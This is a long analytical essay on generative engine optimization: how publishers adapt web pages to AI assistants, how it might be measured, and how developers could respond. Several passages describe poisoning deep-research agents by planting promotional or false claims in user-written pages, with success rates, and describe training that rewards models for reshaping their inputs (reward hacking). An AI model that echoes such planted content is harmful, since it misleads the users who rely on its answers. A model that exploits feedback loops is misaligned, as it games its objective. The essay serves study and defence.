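A deep-research agent runs many searches and writes a long report with citations. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, found that such agents often end up with the same few pages, so running many searches may not make them much harder to mislead. They gave three open systems 176 questions on 11 topics. Pages that users can write or edit, such as Reddit threads and Wikipedia articles, made up 17% to 23% of what the agents retrieved. One agent found the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a group about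 comparing products.

The researchers then simulated a small promotional addition to one such page, without changing the real web. When an agent received the altered search result, its report mentioned the promoted name 38% to 51% of the time. Altering several pages raised this to between 42% and 62%. The share of all reports that mention the name is lower, because the altered text doesn't always reach the agent. For example, if the text reaches the agent in 60% of runs and 45% of those reports mention the name, then 27% of all reports mention it.

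In a further simulation with 460 risky questions about dietary supplements, altering one page caused 10% of reports to recommend a fake compound. A Reddit community about supplements had already noticed real attempts to do this and changed its moderation. The study measured only how often commercial agents cited the kind of page altered in the simulation, which made up 12.1% of Gemini Deep Research's citations. Testing an attack on Gemini would have meant planting false posts on the real web.

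Ignoring everything users write would stop the manipulation, but Zhang and colleagues found that it also made the reports worse. People on forums often know things that no company would put on its website, such as which hotel has thin walls.

### Five pages with one source

Several pages that agree are better evidence than one, but only if they weren't copied from each other. Suppose an assistant finds five pages on whether the Port Ellery ferry runs on winter Sundays. Each has an 80% chance of being right, and their errors are independent. An assistant that follows the majority will be right about 94% of the time. If four of the pages are copies of the fifth, it will be right only 80% of the time, although it can still cite all five.

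Lian Yunbo of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, told Beijing Youth Daily that a claim is more likely to end up in an answer that looks like a consensus when it appears many times, in a tidy format and from apparently different sources. He compared this to giving the model a reference room whose contents someone has doctored.

Germain's hot dog claim may be a small example of this. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider tried to take his title with an article about a later contest, but the assistant still named him champion. Germain thinks the BBC and several blogs had strengthened his claim by repeating it, even though the BBC article said it was false.

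Language models could produce such copies in enormous numbers. In the simulated ranking contests, the models' texts were more alike than students' were, and some search systems favour machine-written pages, which would help the copies get retrieved. There is much less field evidence. *GEOHunter* and Seer Interactive both found signs of copying, but neither measured how it affected the accuracy of answers. The agents in Zhang and colleagues' study also kept returning to the same pages, but many of these were ordinary forum threads, so machine-written text isn't needed to explain the repetition. Nobody seems to have followed a subject over time to see whether machine-written pages that cite one another make the retrieved pages less varied or less accurate.

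### Which questions are most exposed?

Planted claims are most likely to appear in answers about new and obscure subjects. In Guerra and colleagues' study, claims attached to a recent event had the highest success rate, with 3.6 times the average odds. The event also has to be fairly obscure. When the researchers attached a silly claim about a nail salon company to the heavily reported Epstein files, it appeared in only one of nine answers. Local businesses are vulnerable because, like obscure events, they have little written about them. There may be only two or three pages about a nine-room hotel.

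Adapted content can distort product recommendations even when there are plenty of pages to draw on, because so many of those pages come from people with something to sell. In China, much of the demand for GEO comes from lesser-known brands. Makers of health products, therapeutic devices and cosmetics are especially keen to use it. They have high margins and weak industry standards, according to Beijing Youth Daily.

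Assistants do best on subjects that many independent authors have covered, such as Germain's example of Plato's main ideas. In Guerra and colleagues' study, they also did better than expected on loaded questions about conspiracies, where the odds that an answer included the planted page were 0.29 times the average. The researchers suggest that such questions may trigger the assistants' safeguards, but they didn't test this.

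It is unclear whether newer models resist manipulation better. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was the newest and most robust model in *SafeGEO*, but it still ranked the flawed product in its top three 72.6% of the time when shown the misleading page. It was much larger than the other three models, so its advantage may come from size rather than age. Claude's good result in the hot dog test is a single case. Guerra and colleagues found no clear difference between three companies' assistants, but they didn't compare older and newer versions of the same assistant.

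Better search could help with problems that a better model can't fix. On October 17, 2026, DeepSeek announced that its own search service would filter out GEO manipulation and low-quality AI-generated text. The commentator 寻空 (2026) points out in *留给GEO的时间不多了 AI推荐需更可信* that announcing a filter doesn't mean it can recognize every manipulation. A filter can remove a hundred copied rankings of road bikes, but it will struggle to catch a single well-written page that gives the wrong walking time to the ferry.

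## How can a change across the whole web be measured?

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether AI assistants have changed hotel websites. She asks ChatGPT about hotels, opens the pages it cites and finds question blocks on half of them. She still doesn't know how many hotel pages had question blocks in 2021, or whether ChatGPT is just more likely to cite pages that have them.

The researcher needs a fixed sample of questions, because other questions would bring up other kinds of pages. She also needs a baseline from before assistants could search the web, which web archives can provide. She has to collect the pages repeatedly over months or years and ask each question several times at each collection, since assistants often cite different sources for the same question. The hardest part is distinguishing adaptation to assistants from ordinary SEO and from the use of chatbots as writing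 aids. The Heron's owner may have added questions and answers to rank higher on Google, or a chatbot may have added them while correcting the owner's spelling.

The total can also change without anyone editing a page. Suppose 20% of hotel pages and 2% of newspaper pages contain GEO edits. If hotel pages make up 40% of the sample and newspaper pages make up the rest, 9.2% of the sampled pages contain them. If some newspapers then block the researcher's crawler and the hotels' share rises to 60%, the figure becomes 12.8%.

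### Training a detector on pairs of pages

No study seems to have met all these requirements for GEO. Chu, Leng and colleagues (2026) came closest in *GEO-Flag*, where they trained a detector to recognize GEO edits in a page's text. For each of 400 questions about health, finance, technology and travel, they found one page from before October 2022, when ChatGPT was not yet public. They had language models make two more versions of each page without GEO, one by polishing its grammar and phrasing and one by writing a new article from a summary. They then applied eight families of GEO methods to the human-written and machine-written versions, which gave them 2,000 optimized pages and 1,200 ordinary ones. Two people edited 200 of the optimized pages by hand.

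Although software does much of the rewriting, an existing detector of AI-written text would mostly measure how many people use chatbots. Pangram, a commercial detector, did well on the task overall, but its scores imply that it also flagged about 81% of the machine-written pages that nobody had optimized, compared with 4% of the ordinary pages that people had originally written.

Chu and colleagues' solution was to train their detector on pairs of pages. The detector gives each page a score, and a score above zero means GEO. One kind of pair consists of an original page and its optimized version, whose score should be at least 2 points higher. The other consists of an original and its polished version, whose scores should be the same. Training tries to make this total as small as possible:

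penalty = classification error + average of max(0, 2 − rise after GEO edits) + average of |change after polishing|

If the Heron's original page scores −1.5 and the optimized version scores 0, the rise of 1.5 is half a point too small, which adds 0.5 to the penalty for that pair. If a polished version scores −1.1, the rise of 0.4 is added to the penalty, because polishing alone shouldn't change the score. Both pages in a pair have the same subject and original author, so the detector can't use either to tell the pages apart and has to learn from the edits.

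With paired training, the detector's accuracy rose from 84% to 93%. On 281 new pairs, it caught 89% of the optimized pages and wrongly flagged 3 of the originals. Hand edits are harder to recognize. When the researchers trained a version to classify pages by the method behind them, it correctly identified 76% of the hand-edited pages, up from 33% without paired training.

### One page in eleven

Chu and colleagues then ran the detector on search results. They used 1,000 queries from real users and the links that Grossman and colleagues had collected for those queries from Google's ordinary results and Gemini's answers. In late July 2026 they downloaded the pages and got usable text from 10,095 of the 13,985 addresses. Most of the missing pages were on sites that blocked automated visitors, so the sample may over-represent publishers who want software to read their pages.

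The detector flagged 898 pages, or 8.9%. The rate was 9.1% for pages from Gemini and 8.1% for pages from Google. Weighting every query equally gives a gap of 1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.5 to 2.4.

The detector flagged none of the 613 Wikipedia pages, 4% of 434 YouTube pages and 20% of 54 Amazon pages. Chu and colleagues suggest that commercial sites have more reason to optimize. But with so few Amazon pages, the share it would flag across the whole site could be anywhere from about 12% to 33%. The detector was also trained on articles about health and travel, with no shopping questions, so it may wrongly flag a listing that is full of measurements. Wikipedia, by contrast, was one of the 14 sites that supplied the original training pages.

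The share of flagged pages was much higher among recently changed pages:

| Date of last change | Pages | Flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 165 | 4 | 2.4% |
| 2024 | 299 | 21 | 7.0% |
| 2025 | 578 | 74 | 12.8% |
| 2026 | 642 | 105 | 16.4% |
| No usable date | 8,119 | 682 | 8.4% |

Chu and colleagues stress that the trend in this table does not prove that GEO adoption is growing. Only a fifth of the pages carried a usable date, and that date is when the publisher says the page last changed, which may not be when anyone optimized it. A hotel that optimized its page in 2024 and updates its prices every month belongs in the 2026 row, as does a page whose owner changed only the date. The researchers also downloaded all the pages in the same week, so the table compares neglected pages with well-maintained ones and cannot show what the web looked like in 2024.

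The researchers also rated 6,663 citations on the flagged pages and found 69% hard to verify, usually because the cited publisher had little editorial accountability. The figure was 74% for flagged pages from Gemini and 46% for those from Google. The ratings came from a language model that was 83% accurate in an earlier test. It did not check whether the cited claims were true, and it did not rate citations on unflagged pages, so 69% may be normal for the web.

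### Correcting for the detector's mistakes

The flagged pages include optimized pages that the detector caught and ordinary pages that it flagged by mistake:

flagged rate = true rate × recall + (1 − true rate) × false-positive rate

Recall is the share of optimized pages that the detector catches, and the false-positive rate is the share of ordinary pages that it wrongly flags. Solving for the true rate gives

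true rate = (flagged rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

With a recall of 0.89 and a false-positive rate of 1.1% (3 of 281), the true rate is (0.089 − 0.011)/(0.89 − 0.011), or 8.9%. This is the same as the measured rate because the missed pages and false alarms nearly cancel out. But if the false-positive rate is 5%, the true rate is only 4.6%, and if the false-positive rate is 8.9%, there may be no optimized pages at all.

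The 1.1% may well be too low for the web of 2026. The 281 control pages predate October 2022, and Chu and colleagues collected them the same way as the training pages, which came from Wikipedia and established publishers such as the BBC and *Nature*, not from small businesses that had spent years on SEO. A 2019 hotel page with a short answer under every heading, written to win a featured snippet, might also set off the detector.

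Machine-written pages can also inflate the estimate. The detector's benchmark scores imply that, among pages without GEO, it wrongly flagged about 12% of machine-written ones but only about 1% of those originally written by people. If a quarter of ordinary pages were machine-written, the average false-positive rate would be about 3.5%, and the estimated true rate would fall to 6.3%. Machine writing could also explain some of the increase in the table. If it accounted for 10% of the pages last changed in 2024 and 50% of those last changed in 2026, the detector would flag about 2% and 6% of them even if nobody had optimized any.

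It would be useful to run the detector on archived commercial pages from 2019 that ranked well in Google. These pages predate ChatGPT, so the share flagged would show how often the detector misclassifies ordinary SEO as GEO.

### How much of the web is machine-written?

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) did this kind of check for AI-written text in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots that Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, took between January 2019 and August 2026. They had set their main detector to flag 1% of human-written benchmark texts. On pages from before 2022, when there was hardly any AI text, it flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. A false-positive rate of 5% for the GEO detector is therefore quite plausible.

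The researchers used the old pages to estimate false positives for different kinds of page, and labelled AI text to estimate how much AI text the detectors missed. After these corrections, about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and has grown by 8.1 points a year since then. The mix of sites had also changed slightly, as in the example with hotels and newspapers, but most of the growth came from rising rates within groups of similarly well-connected sites.

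In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) estimated that 10% of English-language pages were AI-written in July 2026, while Visokay and colleagues estimated 33% for English-only pages a month later. Both teams ran the open version of Pangram on pages from Common Crawl. But Bestvater and colleagues flagged only about 1% of .com pages from 2021, so they evidently used a stricter setting, and they reported the share flagged without correcting for AI text that the detector missed. Pew Research Center, which published their study, drew 10,000 pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots and notes that the archive probably underrepresents sites with paywalls or logins.

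Estimates also depend on whether researchers count all pages or only new ones. Bestvater and colleagues flagged over a third of pages published since ChatGPT's release. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) examined English-language websites first published in the 33 months up to May 2025. By the end of that period, about 35% were fully or partly AI-generated, according to The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform*. Other studies put the figure at about 9% for American newspaper articles and up to 24% for corporate press releases.

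None of these numbers measures adaptation to assistants. People use chatbots to write because it is quick, and they can optimize a page for assistants without using a chatbot. AI text is most common where publishers have something to sell. Visokay and colleagues found it on 30% of .com pages and 6% of .gov pages. It is also more common on obscure sites than on well-connected ones. Businesses trying to get cited by assistants could produce this pattern, but so could small businesses that can't afford a writer.

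In *SlopShape*, Madler (2026) tried to identify machine-written company blogs by their structure, because changing a few words can fool many detectors. Madler, who works at Sitefire, collected 2,250 posts from before ChatGPT and had five language models each write a version from a brief based on each post. A classifier then sorted human from machine-written posts using 176 features of how they presented arguments and evidence. In the test, it missed 9 of 1,450 machine-written posts, or 18 after the models had reworded them. It also misclassified 20 of 290 human posts, about 7%, as machine-written.

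The typical machine-written post states its main point and announces its structure at the start, contrasts a modern method with an old one, and repeats the main point at the end. GEO consultants also recommend putting the main point first. When a company blog post from 2026 does this, we can't tell from its structure alone whether the company wanted AI assistants to cite it or just accepted a chatbot's first draft.

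### Similar pages and unequal citations

If publishers copy whatever assistants cite, their pages should become more alike. Researchers can test this by averaging the similarity in meaning between all pairs of pages. Dolezal and colleagues found that meanings became less diverse and the tone more positive as AI text spread. They found no statistically significant evidence for four other common fears, including a loss of factual accuracy.

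Average similarity can also rise because more people are writing about the same subject. Comparing pages that answer the same question, such as which hotels near the Port Ellery ferry take dogs, is a better way to find copying. Even then, the pages may have become alike because the hotels' owners use the same chatbot to write them. Madler measured how unusual each post's structure was compared with the others. On a scale from 0 for the most common structures to 100 for the rarest, human posts averaged 84 and machine-written posts 44. A web with more machine-written posts would therefore probably look more uniform even if assistants had never cited anything.

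Another measure is how unequally assistants distribute citations among websites. The Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes, is 0 when every site gets the same number and approaches 1 when a single site gets nearly all of them:

Gini = (sum of the differences between all pairs of sites) / (number of sites × total citations)

If four hotel sites get 1, 1, 2 and 16 citations, the six differences add up to 46, and the coefficient is 46/(4 × 20), or about 0.58. Schulte and colleagues found an average of 0.72 for their German-language questions, ranging from 0.67 for Perplexity to 0.78 for Google's AI Mode. They had no figures from earlier years or from ordinary search, so nobody can tell from their results whether assistants have made attention more unequal. The coefficient describes what assistants select, not what people publish, though a high value does mean that publishers have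 only a few successful sites to copy.

### How far can a platform move publishers?

*Performative power* is a measure of how much a platform can change people's behaviour by changing its own algorithm. *Performative Power* (2022) introduced it for use in debates about competition. For each change the platform could make, one takes the average difference between what people do now and what they would do after the change. The platform's power is the largest such average:

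power = max over possible changes of [average distance(behaviour now, behaviour after the change)]

In Port Ellery, the distance could be 1 if a hotel would add a paragraph about dogs and 0 if it wouldn't. If some change to the assistant would lead 5 of 20 hotels to add one, the assistant's power over them is at least 0.25. It could be higher, because a different change might lead more hotels to do so. A researcher can therefore find a minimum for this power from a single change, without knowing how the algorithm works.

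The paper uses an earlier study of search advertising to estimate the minimum power a search engine has over people who click. In that study, moving an advertisement from the second position to the first brought 0.0048 more clicks each time it appeared, an increase of 21%. The estimate does not cover the search engine's power over people who publish.

*Performative Prediction* (2023) applies the measure to the European Commission's case about Google's treatment of rival shopping services. Those services also got visitors from elsewhere, so Google's power over their total traffic depended on how much of it came through Google. If Google supplied half of a service's visitors and a lower position reduced that half by 40%, the service would lose 20% of its total traffic. An assistant that brings a hotel one guest in fifty has little power over the hotel's bookings, but it may have more power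 over what the owner writes if she expects that share to grow.

No one seems to have estimated yet how much an AI assistant affects what publishers write. The natural experiments with newspapers' Facebook posts come closest, but they concern an older platform.

### A study that could show cause

*From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* leaves causal claims to studies that rewrite randomly chosen pages and query assistants repeatedly. Those experiments can show how a page affects an assistant, but to show how the assistant affects what people publish, researchers need a change in the assistant and a comparison group of publishers that the change doesn't reach.

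*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) measured the effect of Google's AI Overviews by comparing English Wikipedia articles with the same articles in German and French. The summaries reduced search traffic to the English versions by about 5%. This shows how the rewards for publishing changed, but not whether anyone published different things.

Zhang, Cui and Zhang (2026), in *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem*, came closer by studying what people post on Reddit. Google keeps Reddit's adult communities out of AI Overviews, but they still appear in ordinary search. The researchers compared these communities with others before and after August 15, 2024, when Google extended AI Overviews to six more countries. Daily comments in the other communities rose by 12.0% relative to the adult ones. The effect was stronger in communities that discuss opinions and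 experiences than in those that exchange facts. The study found no clear effect on the number of new posts.

This comparison has weaknesses. Google had already been showing AI Overviews to American users since May, and adult communities may have followed a different trend for other reasons. The researchers also counted comments without testing whether people wrote them differently. Readers who arrive from Google and join a discussion aren't necessarily trying to be cited.

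A study of how publishers adapt could compare their pages before and after a new model or a policy change, such as DeepSeek's new filter against GEO manipulation. The researchers would choose publishers from a source independent of any assistant, such as a business register, and save those publishers' pages every week. If they followed only the pages that DeepSeek cited, they could mistake a change in what it cited for a change in what people wrote.

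Researchers would first have to confirm that the assistant had changed. They could ask it the same set of questions many times before and after the break and look only at pages whose text had not changed. If ranked lists among those pages lost citations, the assistant had probably become less likely to cite lists. They would then compare companies whose customers mostly use DeepSeek with similar companies whose customers mostly use other assistants, much as Zhao and Berman compared newspapers that blocked AI crawlers with those that had not.

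Suppose the share of companies publishing ranked lists fell from 40% to 25% in the first group and from 38% to 31% in the second. The estimated effect is the first group's fall of 15 percentage points minus the second group's fall of 7, which is a fall of 8 points. The 7 points would represent the combined effect of everything that influenced both groups, such as bad publicity about lists or a new fashion in SEO.

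Detector errors matter less in this design. If the GEO detector's error rates are the same in both groups and stay constant over time, its false positives largely cancel out, and the measured effect is the true effect multiplied by the difference between recall and the false-positive rate. With a recall of 0.89 and a false-positive rate of 5%, a true fall of 8 points would be measured as 6.7 points. But if one group adopts chatbots for writing faster than the other, its false-positive rate will also rise faster, so the researchers would have to track machine writing separately in each group.

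Researchers should also compare the groups' earlier trends and, as Shen did, repeat the calculation for dates when nothing happened. A change to an ordinary search engine in the same month could distort the comparison if one group depended on it more. The groups may also influence each other: if companies that don't depend on DeepSeek copy competitors that do, both groups will change and the study will underestimate the effect.

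The main practical difficulty is that the assistant may change again before slower publishers have reacted. Researchers could address this by following the same publishers through several changes, especially if an assistant begins to reward a feature and later stops. If publishers add the feature after the first change and drop it after the second, while the comparison group does neither, ordinary SEO and the spread of chatbots become much less likely explanations.

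## Can developers foresee and weaken the loop?

Unlike outside researchers, an assistant's developer knows in advance when the selection rule will change. The developer can also test a new rule before release, usually on a saved set of questions and pages. But this test can't show how hotels will rewrite their pages once the rule is in use. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) similarly criticizes most tests of language models for using a fixed set of inputs, although people change how they word their requests as they get to know a model. Travellers' questions may therefore change along with the hotels' pages.

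### A rule that changes its own test

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that nobody could reliably forecast the economy, because any forecast that people trusted would change what they did. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give two modern examples in their review, *Performative Prediction*. When a video service predicts that someone will like a video, it shows the video prominently, which makes the prediction more likely to come true. When a traffic service predicts that a road will be empty, drivers choose that road and fill it.

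In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a public forecast can be right even when people react to it. Suppose a trade magazine forecasts what share of Port Ellery's hotels will mention dogs next year, and the hotels react. A forecast of 0% can't be too high and a forecast of 100% can't be too low, so if the outcome changes smoothly with the forecast, at least one forecast must be exactly right.

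Perdomo, Zrnic and two colleagues brought the idea to machine learning in 2020, in a paper also called *Performative Prediction*. Applied to an assistant, it means that the developer chooses a selection rule, publishers respond, and the rule's real error is its error on the pages that exist after they have responded:

performative risk of a rule = average error of the rule on the web that the rule produces

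Suppose a developer is choosing between two rules for recommending hotels. Rule A favours pages that give a walking time to the ferry, and rule B favours pages whose facts another website confirms. The table uses invented numbers to show how often each rule would recommend a suitable hotel.

| | Today's pages | Pages adapted to rule A | Pages adapted to rule B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 80% | 60% | 78% |
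| Rule B | 75% | 58% | 72% |

Rule A looks better than rule B on today's pages. Once every hotel gives a walking time, true or not, rule A's success rate falls to 60%. But rule B would do even worse on those pages, because few hotels have had their facts listed elsewhere. The developer therefore sees no reason in the data to switch. Perdomo and colleagues call such a rule performatively stable, and the later review compares stable rules to echo chambers.

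Rule B would have been the better choice, because it gets 72% on the web it produces. But a developer who keeps choosing the best rule for the current web won't stay with it. While rule B is in use, hotels have no reason to invent walking times, so walking times become a good sign again and rule A would get 78%. The developer will then switch to A and end up at 60% once hotels start inventing walking times again.

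Developers often deal with a changing web by retraining on fresh data. Perdomo and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, this leads to a stable rule. Each round of retraining leaves at most a fraction r of the previous distance from that rule, where

r = ε × β / γ

Here ε measures how strongly the web responds to a change in the rule, β how strongly a change in the web affects training, and γ how sharply the error rises as the rule moves away from the best one. If r is 0.5, five rounds of retraining leave at most about 3% of the original distance. If r is 1 or more, retraining may never settle. Nobody seems to have measured ε for publishers.

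The basic theory also assumes that the same rule always produces the same web, regardless of what the web looked like before. This is doubtful for publishers, since a hotel that has added a question block may leave it there for years, even if the rule changes. Researchers have proposed extensions that relax this assumption.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, warns against treating the theory as a restatement of Goodhart's law. A rule can also improve the thing it measures. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning (fitting the current data better) from steering (moving the data to where the rule works better). Google's 2015 announcement about pages readable on a phone was an attempt at steering, and probably a useful one.

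### Rehearsing with simulated publishers

A developer could estimate the two right-hand columns of the table by letting simulated publishers rewrite their pages against each planned rule. *CSP* describes a simulator that does something similar for search rankings. In each contest, four or five copies of a language model compete to rank first for one query. Each copy has a persona, such as an English teacher or a professional editor, and rewrites its text in each of 30 rounds. It receives past rankings and competing texts, but not the ranking formula. The simulator's user can change the formula or add penalties for copying.

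The models copied each other outright only slightly more often than the students in the comparison, who had competed in groups of four for seven rounds. In the seventh round, the student groups still had an average of 3.8 distinct texts out of four, compared with 3.75 and 3.6 for the models under two different prompts. The models' winning texts scored 2.3 to 2.7 out of 3 for quality, compared with 2.05 to 2.15 for the students'.

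The two groups differed more in how wins were distributed. The most successful student in a group won about 66% of the rounds on average, and the most successful model about 35%. Among four equally good players, luck alone would give the most successful one about 46% over the students' seven rounds and 34% over the models' 30. So some students were better than others, while the models' wins were close to what chance would produce. Real publishers probably differ even more than the students did, since some are hotel chains with marketing departments and others are nine-room hotels.

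A more serious problem with the simulator is that changing the ranking formula made hardly any difference to how the texts developed, while changing the language model or its prompt made a large one. When Google's Gemma played the publishers, only about half of the five texts remained distinct, far fewer than with Meta's Llama. A developer who compared rules A and B in the simulator might therefore learn more about Gemma and Llama than about the rules.

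However, all three formulas in that comparison rewarded similarity between the text and the query, two by meaning and one by shared words. A bigger change, such as checking facts, might produce a bigger response. Goren and Tennenholtz's students did follow the ranking formula when it favoured a narrow topic.

A better rehearsal would combine this simulator with Kim and colleagues' test system, which includes a search step and written answers but lets only one page change, and only once. It would use several language models as publishers, give them different budgets and allow some of them to lie. The developer should first try it on a past ranking change for which archived pages show how publishers responded. If the simulated publishers respond differently from the real ones, the developer has little reason to trust their response to a new rule.

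### When training rewards a changed web

Developers might also unintentionally train an assistant to exploit publishers' reactions. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, pointed out that a news recommender can predict clicks more accurately either by modeling its audience better or by changing that audience, for example by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict.

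The researchers tested this with a simple task. A program has to predict two random numbers, each of which is zero on average, so the best guess for both is zero. But if the program guesses more than 0.5 for the second number, the first becomes easier to predict in the next round. With an ordinary training method, which reduces the current error step by step, the program kept making its most accurate guess. The researchers then added an outer process that trained several programs side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. Because this process compared results over a longer period, programs could learn to make a bad guess now in exchange for an easier task later.

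In a simulated news service, recommenders trained with the outer process changed users' interests earlier, faster and more than those trained without it. The simulation was designed to allow such changes, so the experiment shows that a training method can exploit them, but not how often real recommenders do.

Something similar could happen if a developer ran several versions of an assistant for months and kept the one with the best user ratings. A version that cited only hotels with clear price lists might lead more hotels to publish them, which would improve its answers. Krueger and colleagues stress that such changes can be welcome. But a version might also do well because it led publishers to repeat one another, which would make its answers look well supported.

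Still, versions of an assistant that compete in this way all read the same web. If one version leads hotels to publish clearer prices, its rivals benefit too, so the developer has less reason to prefer it. Krueger and colleagues propose a similar remedy, context swapping, which moves programs between copies of the environment so that none can benefit from its own earlier changes. It worked in the simple tests but not in the simulated news service, so a shared web may not be enough protection either.

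There seems to be no evidence that any assistant's source preferences arose like this. Pan, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*, showed that a language model can cause harmful side effects when its outputs change the world, which then changes its inputs. These effects arose while the model was in use, without further training, and the study wasn't about choosing sources. *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test* proposes another of Krueger's tests for language models, in which a system plays a prisoner's dilemma against its past and future selves. A developer could build a version in which the model chooses sources and its choices affect which pages it sees next.

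### What a false claim earns

Developers can also try to make manipulation less profitable. A publisher's monthly gain from a false claim is roughly

gain = p × V − c − q × L

where V is what a place in the answers is worth, p is the chance that the claim wins that place, c is the cost of making it, q is the chance that the developer detects it, and L is what the publisher then loses.

Suppose the Heron's owner is tempted to write that the ferry is three minutes away. If V is $400, p is 30%, c is $10, q is 2% and L is $1,000, she gains $90. Someone posting from an anonymous account they plan to abandon has nothing to lose, so they gain $110. The table shows three countermeasures, each just strong enough to remove the hotel owner's gain.

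| | Hotel | Disposable account |
|---|---|---|
| No countermeasure | $90 | $110 |
| Faking costs $100 instead of $10 | $0 | $20 |
| The claim succeeds 7.5% of the time instead of 30% | $0 | $20 |
| The developer detects 11% of false claims instead of 2% | $0 | $110 |

Penalties work on publishers who care about their website's future, but they do little against an account with nine followers unless the developer catches it before its article reaches any answers. Catching it that early would also lower p.

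### Features that are costly to fake

On May 15, 2026, Google (2026) announced a guide for website owners who want to appear in its AI answers. Google advises them to publish "non-commodity" content that not just anyone could have written. Its example of commodity content is "7 Tips for First-Time Homebuyers", which it contrasts with a first-hand account of waiving a house inspection that includes a look inside the sewer line.

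Real experience takes effort to gain, but a language model can invent a story about a sewer line as easily as it can write seven tips. Signs from other people, such as newspaper coverage or reviews from guests whose bookings a travel site has confirmed, are harder to fake.

AI Overviews may already depend heavily on such signs. On three dates between April and June 2026, Lily Ray checked Google's answers to 100 questions about the best business software. The answers cited 323 lists whose publishers had ranked themselves, but in 224 cases (69%) they did not recommend the publisher. In the examples she examined more closely, the recommended companies usually had many more links and mentions elsewhere.

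Ray believes that Google changed how it treats these lists, but the 69% figure can't show this without a comparable figure from before the supposed change. Little-known companies may always have had trouble getting recommended, with or without a list. The result still suggests that publishing such a list is a poor way for an unknown company to get ahead.

A company can get around this measure by buying mentions, as brands do from the Chinese network. Google's guide says that seeking "inauthentic" mentions is less helpful than it might seem, and that Google relies on other systems to block spam. The measure can also hurt honest newcomers. A nine-room hotel won't have thousands of links, however good it is, although it can get confirmed reviews by having guests. Whether a fake is too expensive to be worthwhile also depends on the reward, so even a $100 fake becomes profitable again if a place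 in the answers becomes worth $1,000 a month.

### Confirmation and variety

An assistant can check a claim against a source that the publisher doesn't control. For example, it could use a map to work out the walking time from the Heron to the ferry, and ignore both hotels' versions. This lowers p for a false claim without punishing anyone for how a page is written.

The best available evidence comes from tests of single answers. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, making a model list the evidence for and against each claim kept many, but far from all, of the flawed products out of the top three. No study seems to have tested whether publishers lie less when an assistant checks their claims. Checking early probably helps. In a post on AI search quoted by Search Engine Journal, Microsoft warns that errors in the first searches "compound through subsequent reasoning steps" without anyone noticing.

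If an assistant requires five confirmations of a claim, a vendor can plant the same claim on five websites. That takes about five times as much work, which a vendor with hundreds of accounts can manage. The assistant therefore has to check where the confirmations come from as well as count them. It also needs a way to handle true facts that appear in only one place, such as a new ferry timetable or a guest's remark about thin walls. Naming the single source in the answer would be better than leaving the fact out.

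Varying the selection makes it harder for publishers to learn what works. Suppose an edit raises a page's chance of a citation from 20% to 25%. A publisher would need about 1,100 answers for each version of the page to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. The Heron's owner will never collect that many. An agency with tracking software can do so in a day, so random variation mostly gives agencies an advantage over small publishers. Users also lose something whenever the assistant picks a worse source for the sake of variety.

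Rewarding pages for differing from one another discourages copying more directly, but Reinman and colleagues showed that it can leave publishers without a stable outcome. It may also prevent useful copying. If the Anchor's page has a clear paragraph about dogs, travellers benefit when the Heron copies the idea. When *CSP* told its simulated publishers not to copy, more of the texts remained distinct, but human raters generally rated them lower for quality and relevance.

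### Google's policy and its spam updates

In May 2026 Google also changed its definition of spam. According to Schwartz's *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode*, the old definition covered techniques that deceive users or manipulate search systems "into ranking content highly". The new one refers to featuring content prominently and adds "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". Google warns that sites that break the rules may rank lower or disappear from the results, and it uses automated systems and human reviewers to find them.

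The policy doesn't explain exactly what counts as manipulating an AI answer. The new guide's one example is making separate pages for every way people might word a question, if the main purpose is to influence rankings or AI responses. The Heron might publish the same separate pages about dogs, parking and the ferry whether it wanted to help its guests or match more searches, so a reviewer would have to guess the owner's purpose.

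Some older rules fit the new practices well. Google bans cloaking, and its examples include inserting text into a page only when a search engine requests it. Time's advertisements for bots also appear only on pages that human visitors don't see. But the ban covers cloaking meant to manipulate rankings and mislead users, and Time labels its advertisements. It is also unclear whether Google's search crawler receives the advertisements.

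Google began rolling out a spam update on June 24, 2026, and finished two days later. It described the update only as "a normal spam update" for all languages and locations, so the timing is the only known connection with the new policy. Observers disagreed about its size. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google June 2026 Spam Update Has Finished Rolling Out* (2026) called it more widespread than usual, and Search Engine Land's *Google June 2026 spam update done rolling out* (2026) described it as a bit bigger than the one in March. Safari Digital (2026), a marketing agency, considered it far milder than March's. All three were reporting impressions, and nobody seems to have measured an effect on AI answers. Because Google released the update everywhere at once, there was no unaffected country to use for comparison. Google's *August 2026 spam update* (2026) records another worldwide release from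 August 18 to 21.

There is more evidence about an unannounced change in January, but it conflicts. Ray examined more than 40 websites whose search traffic began to fall around January 20. Many had published hundreds of lists that ranked their own company first, but they had also mass-produced other pages with AI, so the lists may not have caused the decline. Shopify had more than 100 such lists and, according to Ray, now seems to be removing many of them. If so, it is an example of a publisher reversing course, though its reasons are unknown.

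PPC Land's *Vendor listicles gain 38% median traffic since Google's January demotion* (2026) describes a broader study by the consultant Kevin Indig. Across 2,400 searches, the share with a list of any kind in first place fell from about 19 or 20% in January to about 15% in August. But 62% of vendors' lists gained traffic, and the median vendor list gained 38%.

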